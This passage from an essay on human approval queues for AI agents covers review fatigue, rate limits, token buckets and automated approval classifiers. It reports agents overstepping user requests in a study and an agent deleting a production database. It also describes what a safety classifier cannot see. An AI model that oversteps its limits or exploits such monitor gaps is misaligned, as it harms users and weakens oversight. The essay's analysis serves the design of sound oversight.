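r = (1/κ) · ln(κKπ/θ), or zero if this is negative

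A longer queue raises θ, which shortens every review. The reviewer does not check items with a risk below θ/(κK). In one example, a riskier mix of work lengthens the queue and raises this threshold from about 11 to 33 percent, so the reviewer passes items unchecked even when they have a nearly one in three chance of containing an error.

This reviewer is making the best use of scarce time given those costs, and isn't tired or careless. The result is purely theoretical, but it offers an explanation besides fatigue for why people check less under load. Bartolucci and Vivo do not examine whether hurried reviewers get through fewer requests, but a simple example shows that this can happen.

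### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. One request in ten contains an error, each further minute of review cuts the chance of missing it by about 39 percent, and every missed error costs the reviewer 120 minutes of repairs:

p(r) = 0.1 · exp(−0.5r), with r in minutes

human time per request = r + 12 · exp(−0.5r)

The sustainable rate is the highest arrival rate the reviewer can keep up with, including rework. It equals 60 minutes divided by the human time per request.

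| Review time | Errors caught | Human time per request | Sustainable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 12.0 min | 5.0 an hour |
| 1 min | 39% | 8.3 min | 7.2 an hour |
| 2 min | 63% | 6.4 min | 9.4 an hour |
| 3.6 min | 83% | 5.6 min | 10.7 an hour |
| 6 min | 95% | 6.6 min | 9.1 an hour |
| 10 min | 99% | 10.1 min | 6.0 an hour |

The total human time spent on review and repairs is lowest when one more second of review saves exactly one second of repairs, which happens at r = 2 · ln 6, or about 3.6 minutes. Cutting the review to 1 minute makes each review more than three times as fast, but it adds so much repair time that the sustainable rate falls from 10.7 to 7.2 requests an hour. It also raises the number of errors that get through from 1.7 to 6.1 per 100 requests.

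The sustainable rate is highest when the reviewer works at a moderate pace, much as flow through a simulated door is highest when people move at a moderate pace, though review involves no friction. The agents' speed matters only if a backlog of their requests makes the reviewer hurry.

### How a burst can trap a hurried reviewer

Suppose the agents file 9 requests an hour and the reviewer spends 3.6 minutes on each. Reviews and repairs together take about 50 minutes of every hour, so the reviewer keeps up. Then 20 extra requests arrive at once. The reviewer clears the waiting requests first and does the repairs afterwards, while new requests pile up.

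If the reviewer stays careful, they clear the queue in about two and a half hours, reviewing 43 requests, including those that arrive in the meantime. The repairs that follow take 86 minutes on average, during which 13 new requests arrive. The next rounds start with 8 and then 5 requests, and the effects of the burst are over after about eleven and a half hours.

If the burst makes the reviewer cut each review to 1 minute, the queue is empty after 24 minutes. But the errors missed in that time take an average of 171 minutes to repair. During the repairs, 26 requests arrive, more than in the original burst, and the reviewer hurries again. The next two rounds start with 33 and 42 requests, even though the reviewer has cleared the original burst and the agents are filing the same 9 requests an hour that the reviewer used to manage.

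The rounds shrink only if requests arrive at less than 7.2 an hour, the sustainable rate for 1-minute reviews. Limiting the agents to 8 requests an hour would not be enough, even though a careful reviewer could handle 10.7. The limit has to stay below 7.2 until the queue and the repairs are gone, and can then rise if the reviewer goes back to careful reviews.

A 40-hour week that starts with the 20 extra requests shows what such a limit can gain:

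| | Requests filed during the week | Requests finished, with repairs | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, hurried reviewer | 360 | about 290 | 18 |
| Agents stop for the first 2¾ hours | 335 | about 355 | 7 |
| No limit, careful reviewer | 360 | 380 | 6 |

With the pause, the hurried reviewer deals with the 20 requests and their repairs, then reviews carefully for the rest of the week. The agents file 25 fewer requests, and the reviewer finishes 65 more, with less than half as many errors. This is a true slower-is-faster effect, but it depends on the agents not releasing a new burst of requests when they restart.

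But the careful reviewer in the last row does even better with no limit. The limit helps only because it removes the reason to hurry. If a reviewer can be persuaded to spend 3.6 minutes on each review however long the queue is, the proof for fixed review times applies again and slowing the agents gains nothing.

### Bursts from inside the queue

The weekly figures also assume that work flows evenly, but it would not. At 9 requests an hour, even a careful reviewer misses an error about once every seven hours. Each missed error occupies the reviewer for two hours, during which 18 more requests arrive. So a burst of nearly the original size would build up about once a working day, even if the agents did nothing differently.

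The formula for the average wait gives a similar result. If requests arrived at random at 9 an hour and each took exactly 5.6 minutes of human time, they would wait 14 minutes on average. But a few take two hours longer than the rest, which raises the average wait to about two hours and the queue to around 18 requests. A reviewer inclined to hurry would probably not stay careful for long with a queue that size.

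At 6 requests an hour, the average wait falls to 30 minutes. Lengthening each review from 3.6 to 6 minutes then cuts the wait to 17 minutes. The longer reviews take more human time in total, but they prevent most of the two-hour repairs that hold up the queue.

### When hurrying does not cost time

The effect depends on both the example's high error rate and its long repairs. With this reviewer's skill, hurrying lowers the sustainable rate only if approving a request unread would cause more than 2 minutes of repairs on average. In the example, it causes 12 minutes, because a tenth of requests are faulty and each faulty one takes 120 minutes to repair.

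If only one request in a hundred contained an error, the average would be 1.2 minutes, and the reviewer would get through the most requests, 50 an hour, by reading none of them. If one in a thousand contained an error, careful reading would save time only if a repair took more than 33 hours.

The effect is therefore more plausible for code changes, which often contain mistakes, than for prompts to run a command, nearly all of which are harmless. A limit might still help people catch dangerous commands, but it would slow the work somewhat.

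Slowing agents helps only if the reviewer also gives repair time too little weight. In this example, a reviewer who weighs a minute of repairs the same as a minute of review will never spend less than 3.6 minutes on a review, however long the queue is, because congestion makes time spent on either more valuable. Cutting reviews to 1 minute makes sense only to a reviewer who treats a missed error as taking 33 minutes to repair instead of 120. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this can happen because the penalty for review time rises with congestion while the penalty for an error stays the same. In practice, a reviewer might undervalue repairs because they come days later, or because a manager counts only decisions.

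Another common reason would be that someone else does the repairs. The reviewer who spends 1 minute on each of 9 requests is then busy for only 9 minutes an hour and never has a backlog. The errors cause other people 65 minutes of repairs each hour, more than one person's full-time work, compared with 18 minutes if the reviews were careful. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when customers, auditors or other teams have to deal with its errors. An organisation that looked only at the approval queue would see no slowdown and no reason to limit the agents.

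Human time per request doesn't account for harm that later work can't repair, such as a leaked password file. Preventing that harm is part of the purpose of review.

The example also assumes that a refused request needs no more attention. If the agent instead corrects and resubmits each one, with the same chance of an error, the careful reviewer's sustainable rate falls from 10.7 to about 9.9, and the less careful reviewer's from 7.2 to about 7.0. The careful reviewer's rate falls more because careful reviews send more requests back, but it is still much higher.

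### Requests that go out of date while they wait

A backlog can waste reviewers' time even if they never hurry, because approving one change can make another out of date and force a second review.

Changes by agents often conflict in this way. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five AI agents wrote between December 2024 and July 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that waits for someone to accept or reject it. Nearly four in five were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project.

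The researchers took one pair of simultaneously open requests from each of 747 projects and tried to combine the two changes. They were able to test 716 pairs. The changes conflicted in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent and 41.7 percent of pairs from different agents. But only 0.5 percent of all the overlapping pairs came from different agents.

In about 42 percent of the conflicts, one change had deleted a file that the other modified, or both had created the same file with different contents. Xu and colleagues tested only whether the text of the two changes could be combined. Changes that combine cleanly can still break the program together, so the true conflict rate is probably higher. But some pairs may be rival attempts at the same task, which nobody would want to combine.

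If a fifth of all pairs of changes waiting on the same project conflict, the number of conflicts rises much faster than the length of the queue. Four waiting changes form 6 pairs, with about one conflict. Eight form 28 pairs, with five or six conflicts, and sixteen form 120 pairs, with about 24. Halving the queue would remove roughly three quarters of the conflicts.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested agents' pull requests for conflicts with the main version of each project, which keeps changing while a request waits. Of about 107,000 requests, 27.7 percent conflicted. The rate was about 10 percent for the smallest changes, of around two lines, and nearly 30 percent for changes of 25 lines. The overall figure probably overstates the problem because it covers only requests that were still open or had been closed without being accepted, which leaves out those that people accepted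 quickly.

Agents' changes may not conflict much more often than people's. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects, written mostly by people, in which a person had to intervene in nearly 20 percent of merges. They also cite an estimate that conflicts explain only a little over 1 percent of the rejections of agents' pull requests. Neither of the 2026 studies relates conflicts to how long a change had waited, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much time maintainers spent on conflicts. So there is good evidence that agents' changes conflict, but not that longer waits cause much extra human work.

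How much a limit could save depends on how quickly requests go out of date. In the earlier example, with 30 requests an hour and 3-minute reviews, suppose a waiting request has a 10 percent chance of going out of date each working hour, and the reviewer notices only after reading it.

| | Useful decisions, first day | Useful decisions, second day |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, 30 requests an hour | about 139 of 160 | about 105 of 160 |
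| Limit of 18 an hour | about 137 of 144 | about 137 of 144 |

On the first day the limit doesn't help, because the queue is fairly short most of the time. By the second day the oldest requests have waited for hours, and the reviewer spends a third of the day on work that is no longer usable. The limit then increases the number of useful decisions by about 30 percent.

Software could prevent much of this waste without slowing anyone. Before a person reads a change, a program can test whether it still combines with the main version of the project, as Ogenrwot and Businge did, and with other waiting changes, as Xu and colleagues did. The reviewer could also take the newest requests first, which would avoid reading many outdated ones but leave the oldest unanswered. Unlike these measures, a limit also keeps agents from spending effort on changes that nobody can use.

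Gershenson and Helbing describe a comparable gain in a factory that etches silicon wafers in chemical baths. A single mechanical gripper moved the wafers, and several often needed moving at the same time. Leaving them in the baths slightly longer made it easier to coordinate the moves, and throughput rose by 30 percent.

### Congestion collapse in computer networks

Computer networks are a closer comparison than crowds because their queues lose capacity to wasted work, not friction. In *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, Nagle (1984) described how a network run by Ford Aerospace lost capacity this way.

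The cause is a retry storm. A computer resends a packet of data if no confirmation arrives in time, so a sudden load can fill the network with copies of packets that are still on their way. Eventually the network carries every packet several times and useful throughput falls to a small fraction of normal, which Nagle called congestion collapse.

The collapsed state is stable. Nagle's group deliberately pushed their own network into it, and it stayed there. Adding memory for waiting packets would delay the collapse but make it worse, because packets would wait longer and senders would make more copies. Nagle's group instead had the congested part of the network signal senders to slow down when about half its space for waiting packets was full. Senders then kept only a few packets unconfirmed at a time, which prevented the collapse.

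Another of Nagle's remedies made senders wait so that they could combine small packets. When someone typed to a distant computer, each character went out in its own packet, with 40 bytes of addressing for 1 byte of text. Under the new rule, the sender held back new characters until the receiver had confirmed the previous packet. On a connection with a 5-second round trip, 25 characters typed in 5 seconds went out in two packets instead of 25. An agent that waits for an answer and then submits several related changes together would similarly save a reviewer's time, if reading them together is quicker than reading them one by one.

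Engineers now call failures of this kind metastable. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) collected 22 of them from 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 biggest outages in a decade at Amazon's cloud service. Repeated requests kept more than half of the failures going. In more than half, engineers had to reduce the load to recover because removing the original cause was no longer enough.

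Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers by itself:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ largest amplification

The amplification is the factor by which an overload multiplies the work or reduces the capacity. For example, if senders repeat a request at most twice, the load can at most triple, so the system is safe when its normal load is below a third of its capacity. If agents could file each unanswered request up to three times, a reviewer who can decide 20 requests an hour would be safe below about 7 new requests an hour. Showing the reviewer only one copy of each request would remove this amplification.

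The formula also fits the hurried reviewer. Cutting review time from 3.6 minutes to 1 minute raises the human time per request from 5.6 to 8.3 minutes, a factor of 1.48. Dividing the normal capacity of 10.7 requests an hour by 1.48 gives 7.2. Between those rates, the queue is in what Huang and colleagues call a vulnerable state, in which it works well until something overloads it. Operators often choose to run systems in this state because it is more efficient.

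One of the 22 failures is especially like the reviewer's trap, because the queue itself slowed the service. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which engineers raised the load on a central service. Longer queues filled its memory, clearing the memory took processing time, and the slower processing made the queues longer still. The success rate kept falling until engineers had cut the load far enough.

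Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to parts of a system that each work well alone but disrupt each other. In a retry storm, the sender repeats its requests while the server works through its queue in order. The reviewer's two habits combine in the same way. Hurrying shortens the queue and repairing errors removes the damage, but the repairs lengthen the queue, which leads to more hurrying. This supports changing a habit, for instance by setting a minimum review time, as an alternative to reducing the load.

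The reviewer's trap differs from congestion collapse in three ways. Congestion collapse can destroy most of a network's capacity, while the hurried reviewer in the example loses a third. A person can also notice the pattern and work differently, which a simple server cannot do. Finally, engineers have observed congestion collapse many times, but the evidence for the reviewer's trap is so far only a calculation.

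### Evidence from people and the missing experiment

Services run by people show parts of the trap. *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* uses hospital data to show that staff are more likely to discharge patients early when the unit is full, and it links early discharge to a higher chance that the patient has to come back. A returning patient may need much more capacity than the early discharge freed. Here rework follows hurrying, although patients are not approval requests and a returning patient may have been sicker to begin with.

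Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, model services of this kind. In their model, both the time each customer takes and the chance of a return depend on whether the system is overloaded. They conclude that speeding up during congestion can worsen the congestion by creating more rework.

Such a system may not stay stuck permanently. *Service systems with slowdowns* analyses queues in which service gets slower as congestion grows. When the slowdown is strong, the queue switches at random between a good state and a congested one, because a chance burst can congest it and a chance lull can clear it. An approval queue might also have good and bad weeks with no obvious cause.

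In *Balancing admission control, speedup, and waiting in service systems*, Yom-Tov and Chan study two ways to deal with congestion, limiting arrivals and speeding up service, each with its own drawbacks. This is similar to the choice between slowing agents and hurrying reviewers, but the study is again based on a mathematical model.

There is some evidence that people check less under load, that missed errors can return as work, and that agents' changes conflict. But none of these studies measured all of these effects together in one approval queue, or slowed AI agents down and counted how many requests people then decided correctly. It therefore remains unknown whether real reviewers lose enough time to repairs for a rate limit to increase the number of correct decisions.

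An experiment would have to follow the approved work for days or weeks and count all repairs, no matter who made them. One that lasted a single afternoon would end before any errors came back, so the hurried reviewer in the worked example would seem more productive, deciding up to 60 requests an hour while the careful one decided fewer than 17.

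## How should a limit on agents be set?

A limit can keep reviewers from falling behind only if it controls how much work reaches them. Many software limits control something else, such as how often a program may call a server. An organisation therefore has to decide what to count before it chooses a number.

### Counting actions

The simplest limit caps an agent's actions per minute. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly recommends that companies running agents for several customers limit each customer's rate of requests, bursts of requests and simultaneous calls to a model, so that all customers get a fair share of the computers. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings on how many sub-agents run at once and how often they call other software. These ceilings limit the consequences if sub-agents keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

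Limiting an agent's speed does little for reviewers, because most actions need no approval. At the ratio in OpenAI's snapshot, an agent stops for approval 36 times in a task of 500 actions. At 10 actions a minute, the task takes 50 minutes, plus waiting time. If a limit halves the agent's speed, the task takes 100 minutes, plus waiting time, and the agent still stops 36 times. An agent with a fixed list of tasks therefore files as many requests as before, only more slowly. If the agent always has another task to start, the limit does reduce the requests per hour, but it also halves the amount of reading and testing the agent does per hour, which needs no approval.

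### Counting requests with a token bucket

A limit on approval requests acts directly on the arrival rate. The obvious version allows, say, 18 requests an hour and restarts the count on the hour. Codemia's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* (2026) points out that fixed periods like this allow bursts around each restart. Agents could file 18 requests at 9:59 and another 18 at 10:01, so 36 would arrive within two minutes.

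A token bucket avoids this. It has a capacity, B, and a refill rate, R, and each request uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the software either refuses the request or holds it until the next token arrives. Fairvisor's *Token Bucket* gives the rule for refilling:

tokens = min(tokens + time since last update × R, B)

Suppose R is 18 an hour and B is 6. A new token arrives every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If ten requests come at once while the bucket is full, six go straight to the reviewers and the other four follow one by one, the last after about 13 minutes. In any period of t hours, the number of requests that get through is at most:

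B + R · t

That is 24 in any one hour and 114 in a six-hour day. A larger bucket lets bigger bursts through, while a smaller one can make agents wait even when the reviewers are free.

The bucket refills at the same rate whatever the reviewers are doing. If they spend an unplanned hour in a meeting, up to 24 new requests may be waiting when they come back.

### Counting requests that are waiting

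A cap on waiting requests makes the rate at which agents can file depend on how fast reviewers decide. If the cap is 12, agents can file requests until 12 are undecided, and after that each decision makes room for one more. If the reviewers stop, the agents soon have to stop filing too. The cap also limits the average delay. If the reviewers decide 20 requests an hour, Little's law gives an average time from filing to decision of at most 12 ÷ 20 hours, or 36 minutes.

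Open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub have been able to set such a cap on open pull requests since June 2026. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), the cap applies to people who can't change the project's code directly. Someone who reaches the limit has to close a pull request, or get one accepted, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt contributors they trust.

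Programs that propose updates to the outside code a project depends on have similar caps. Dependabot opens at most five requests at first, according to GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests*. Depfu, a similar service, has a default limit of seven, and according to its documentation, teams that accept updates regularly will never notice it.

However, this kind of cap doesn't limit the number of requests per hour. A reviewer who approves each request in ten seconds makes room for 360 an hour, and the cap doesn't count the work of repairing the errors later. Difficult requests can also block routine ones. If a project leaves five Dependabot requests undecided because each needs other work first, routine updates can't get through either. Adding an hourly limit at least stops quick approvals from letting in so many requests, and Renovate, another update program, has settings for both.

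There is little evidence yet of how well GitHub's cap works. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project: "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." The article gives no figures on whether projects now decide more requests or make better decisions.

Some projects go further and refuse most outside contributions. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes in *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026) that the project Pi automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people, and takes "OSS vacations", or breaks from open-source work. OpenClaw, by contrast, had more than 2,500 pull requests open at the time. Ronacher adds that many requests in such backlogs become too outdated to accept. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes settings that restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators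 or turn them off.

Closing requests unread saves the most time, but it throws away good work from strangers. It also doesn't limit trusted people, and one of them with twenty agents could still overwhelm the reviewers.

### Counting human time

What reviewers actually run out of is time. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap, K, on the total time they spend on review, for example 100 hours a week for all the examiners in an office. They take submissions in order, review each one to the required depth, and carry over whatever they don't finish. The backlog, measured in hours of work, then follows this rule:

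next backlog = max(0, backlog + new work − K)

The cap guarantees that review never takes more than K hours, even if the submissions are harder than expected, but it doesn't guarantee a short wait. If new work averages more than K, the backlog keeps growing, so the institution must also limit what it lets in. The guarantee is also less useful if a long backlog makes reviewers hurry, because the design assumes that every review reaches the required depth. *Flow-by-Flow* is a theoretical proposal for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit, while an organisation has more control over its own agents.

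Reid and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents. They wrote their August 2026 report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, separately for each level of risk and each period of time. To see whether reviewers are coping, an organisation should track six things:

- how long requests have been waiting;
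- approvals per hour;
- the time a reviewer spends on each request;
- how often reviewers pass a request on to someone else;
- how often they overrule the agent;
- the share of deliberately planted errors they catch.

The report gives no numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to find its own.

| What the limit counts | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Use of computers, speed of damage | Most actions need no review |
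| Requests per hour | Arrival rate | Large requests, absent reviewers |
| Requests waiting at once | Length of the queue | Hasty approvals, later repairs |
| Human time | Total work for reviewers | Poor reviews, unless someone tests for them |

### Finding the number

To set a limit on human time, an organisation has to record how long reviews take and how long people on any team later spend fixing errors that got through review.

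Suppose that over several weeks the reviewers decide 1,000 requests, which take 60 hours to review and cause 33 hours of repairs. That is 5.6 minutes of human time per request, the same as for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. With two reviewers who each have 6 hours a day for this work, the sustainable rate is:

720 minutes ÷ 5.6 minutes = about 129 requests a day

This leaves no time to spare. At 85 percent load, the limit would be about 110 requests a day, or 18 an hour. If 40 agents share it equally, each can file fewer than 3 requests a day.

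The margin keeps waits from growing too long. In the formula Bartolucci and Vivo use for the average wait, the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) rises from 5.7 at 85 percent load to 19 at 95 percent, so accepting 12 percent more requests would more than triple the wait. Even at 85 percent, requests in this example would wait about an hour on average, because a two-hour repair sometimes occupies one of the reviewers. At 70 percent, or 90 requests a day, the average wait would be about 23 minutes, so the right margin depends on how long the work can wait.

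A margin also allows for uncertainty in the measurements. The 33 hours of repairs come from only about 17 missed errors, at two hours each. By chance, another 1,000 requests could easily contain as few as 9 or as many as 25, which would put the human time per request between 4.7 and 6.6 minutes. If the true figure is 6.6 minutes, 110 requests a day take up all of the reviewers' time.

Time records don't show how good the reviews are, and missed errors may take weeks to surface. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend inserting known-bad requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest giving people plenty of time to judge past requests, then comparing their decisions with those made under the normal load. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends plotting error rates against workload and setting the limit below the point where errors begin to rise. For example, the two reviewers could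 start at 80 requests a day and raise the limit in steps as long as they keep catching the same share of known-bad requests.

Planting 50 requests at two a day takes five weeks. If reviewers catch 80 percent of them, the margin of error is still about 11 percentage points either way, so a small decline would go unnoticed. Planting more each day would give a faster answer but might make the reviewers look better than they are, since people are more likely to spot threats when threats are common, as in the baggage experiment. The planted requests must also be harmless if someone approves them, as in Anthropic's test.

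One team's limit may not suit another. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the safest share of actions to send for review was 64 percent when the reviewer could handle 10 reviews before tiring, and 72 percent when the reviewer could handle 50. The limit also depends on how many reviewers have the necessary skills. Bartolucci and Vivo advise measuring the capacity of the people who can do the checking, rather than the whole staff. If only one of the two reviewers can judge security changes, those changes need a lower limit of their own.

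### When agents put more into each request

An agent limited to three requests a day may put several changes into each one if it has more work to submit. If the average human time per request then rises from 5.6 to 8 minutes, 110 requests take nearly 15 hours, but the two reviewers have only 12 hours in total.

Patent applicants responded in this way when the European Patent Office began charging higher fees for extra claims in 2008. They filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow*. The paper also simulates a limit on the number of submissions. If submissions stay the same size, the limit keeps the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. If each submission takes 10 to 40 percent more effort every year, overload typically begins in the fifth year, as it does without a limit. The simulation assumes these growth rates and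 that running the limit slows the hiring of reviewers.

Larger requests can also save time. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* describes a Microsoft project, GCToolkit, that used to get a separate request for every routine update, sometimes several a day. It now gets one monthly batch for each type of dependency, which needs one review and one automatic test run. The project already had a cap of ten open requests, but this did not reduce the number of updates. Batching works well here because the updates are alike. If an agent combines unrelated changes, one mistake can force the reviewer to send back all of them.

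A limit can count larger requests more heavily. In Fairvisor's version of the token bucket, a request can use more than one token, and Airbnb weights requests to one of its databases by the work they cause. For approval requests, a token could stand for one minute of expected human time. At 85 percent load, the two reviewers would supply 612 tokens a day.

The expected review time would have to come from something software can count, such as lines and files changed. *Flow-by-Flow* divides each count by its typical value, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. A change with twice the usual number of lines and three times the usual number of files would score 6. Treating low values as 1 prevents a small number of files from cancelling out a huge number of lines. Nobody has tested this score, and *Flow-by-Flow* says institutions should first check it against their own records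 of review time.

### Sharing the limit among agents

Equal shares are simple but wasteful. If half of the 40 agents have nothing to submit, about 55 of the day's 110 places go unused. With one common pool, a few busy agents can take every place. A compromise is to guarantee each agent two requests a day, which reserves 80 places, and leave the other 30 to whichever agents need them. *Tenant-Aware Rate Limiting and Quotas* describes a similar approach at Amazon, which serves each customer's planned use first and quickly rejects sudden extra demand instead of letting it queue indefinitely.

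The shares don't have to be equal. Chris Richardson, a software consultant, argues in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026) that agents can safely work fast on standard code that is easy to test, but should go slowly on a program's core logic. An organisation could set a limit for each part of the program instead of for each agent.

Any allowance per agent has a loophole, because someone who starts ten more agents gets ten more allowances. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, has a similar problem with the limit of two submissions per person per month that it introduced in October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 a month, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. But the rule applies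 only to the person who submits a paper, and an astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. GitHub's cap counts agents' pull requests towards the limit of the person they work for, which closes this loophole for agents.

At arXiv, a refused paper still uses up one of the two places, because moderators have spent time on it (闻乐, 2026). The same rule makes sense for agents, which could otherwise keep submitting variations of a refused request until a tired reviewer approved one.

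Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its volunteers' time determine how much science gets published each month. A limit on agents may likewise hold back useful work. If that work is worth more than the cost of reviewing it, the organisation should add reviewers. In the example, a third reviewer would raise the limit by about 55 requests a day.

### Urgent requests

An urgent repair can get stuck behind routine requests, or be blocked because the day's limit is used up. Dependabot handles security fixes separately for this reason, so a project can receive routine updates once a month and still get a fix for a newly disclosed flaw as soon as one is available.

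The two reviewers could similarly keep 10 of their 110 daily places for urgent requests and review those first. Urgent requests should still count towards the total, because they take just as long to review. Agents shouldn't decide which requests are urgent, because the reserved places may then fill up with routine work. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests defining priority by the formal type of case. For agents, urgent requests could be those linked to a reported outage.

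### What agents do while they wait

Holding back finished work only moves the queue, so it is better to apply the limit before an agent starts a task that will need approval. An agent that has reached its limit can run tests, check whether its earlier changes still fit the current version of the program, and withdraw any that are out of date.

GitHub's cap doesn't count drafts, so agents can keep improving their work while they wait. But drafts can also pile up and go out of date. GitHub expects the cap to make contributors choose which changes they most want reviewed. Agents will do this only if someone gives them a rule for choosing, such as submitting only changes that pass all tests, in an order that a person has set.

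If the software refuses a request at the limit, it should tell the agent when it can next submit, so that the agent doesn't keep repeating the request.

### Tightening the limit after a burst

Suppose 60 extra requests arrive at once, which is 5.6 hours of work. At 85 percent load, the two reviewers have 1.8 hours a day to spare, so clearing the backlog takes just over three days. If the limit drops to 60 percent, or 77 requests a day, they have 4.8 hours a day to spare and clear the backlog early on the second day.

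The lower limit also works if the burst makes the reviewers hurry. In the earlier example, a hurried reviewer could sustain 7.2 requests an hour, or about 86 a day for two people. At the lower limit of 77 a day, the backlog would still shrink, but clearing it would take about six days because of the extra repairs. At the normal limit of 110, the backlog would keep growing.

Temporary limits like this already exist. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes restrictions that projects can turn on for a set time. SocArXiv, a website for social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, while still accepting other papers. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy.

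A fixed end date for a tighter limit on an approval queue is risky, because repairs may still be coming in on that date. Once the repairs are done and the tighter limit ends, the token bucket should start empty and release held requests at its normal rate, so that they don't arrive in a new burst.

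## Is it better to slow agents or to ask people less often?

A rate limit spaces requests out, but a person still has to decide each one. Everyone in a crowd must get through the door, but an organisation can merge, drop or reorder requests, or let software decide them. If software takes over some decisions, the reviewer has more time for the rest and the agents don't have to slow down.

Whether this works better than a limit depends on how well the software chooses. In the earlier example, 240 requests arrive in an eight-hour day, 12 of them harmful, and a reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each request refuses 75 percent of the harmful ones. With a limit of 18 an hour, 144 requests reach the reviewer, about 7 of them harmful. Without a limit, software could approve the 120 requests that look safest and leave the other 120 to the reviewer.

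| | Requests decided | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 18 an hour | 144 | about 2 |
| Software approves 120, including 1 harmful | 240 | about 4 |
| Software approves 120, including 6 harmful | 240 | 7 or 8 |

With good sorting, two thirds more requests get a decision, and the share of harmful approvals rises only slightly. The last row shows what would happen if the software picked requests at random.

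### Rules, plans and sandboxes

The simplest way to sort by risk is to write rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

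One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. A third group set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only 40 percent of the overstepping actions, compared with 60 percent for the group that decided on everything. People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they saw.

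Fewer prompts did not make the second group more careful either. It blocked 54 percent, and the difference from the first group could be chance. But people spent only about two minutes in total on their decisions, so they had little time to tire. The experiment is better evidence about how people use rules than about approval fatigue.

Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one. When Claude Code users approve a plan, they also choose whether to review each edit or let auto mode take over. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the agent's commands may do something else. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The usual command deletes only those files in one project, but in another it also deletes the source code and its history, because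 the project's settings determine what the command deletes.

A sandbox limits the damage from such surprises, and in OpenAI's snapshot only about one action in fourteen had to leave it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability, and network access breaks the isolation. The boundary also tends to widen. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" expands an agent's permissions, and that the products they studied have no principled way to narrow them again. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database during a development task because its sandbox gave it write access to live systems.

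### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines rules with automated review. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through these checks in order, with some exceptions:

1. If one of the user's rules covers the action, that rule settles it. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review, unless the files are on a protected list.
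3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a second model called the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second runs only on the few actions that the first flags, and reasons at length before deciding. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent.

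The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks context, so if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, it can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

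After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be blocked twenty times by chance. Repeated blocks usually have another cause, most often that the classifier has too little information about the user's systems. In an unattended run, the agent continues without the blocked action.

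In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m., producing three code changes. Under manual approval, it would have stopped at its first prompt and waited until morning.

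### How often auto mode is wrong

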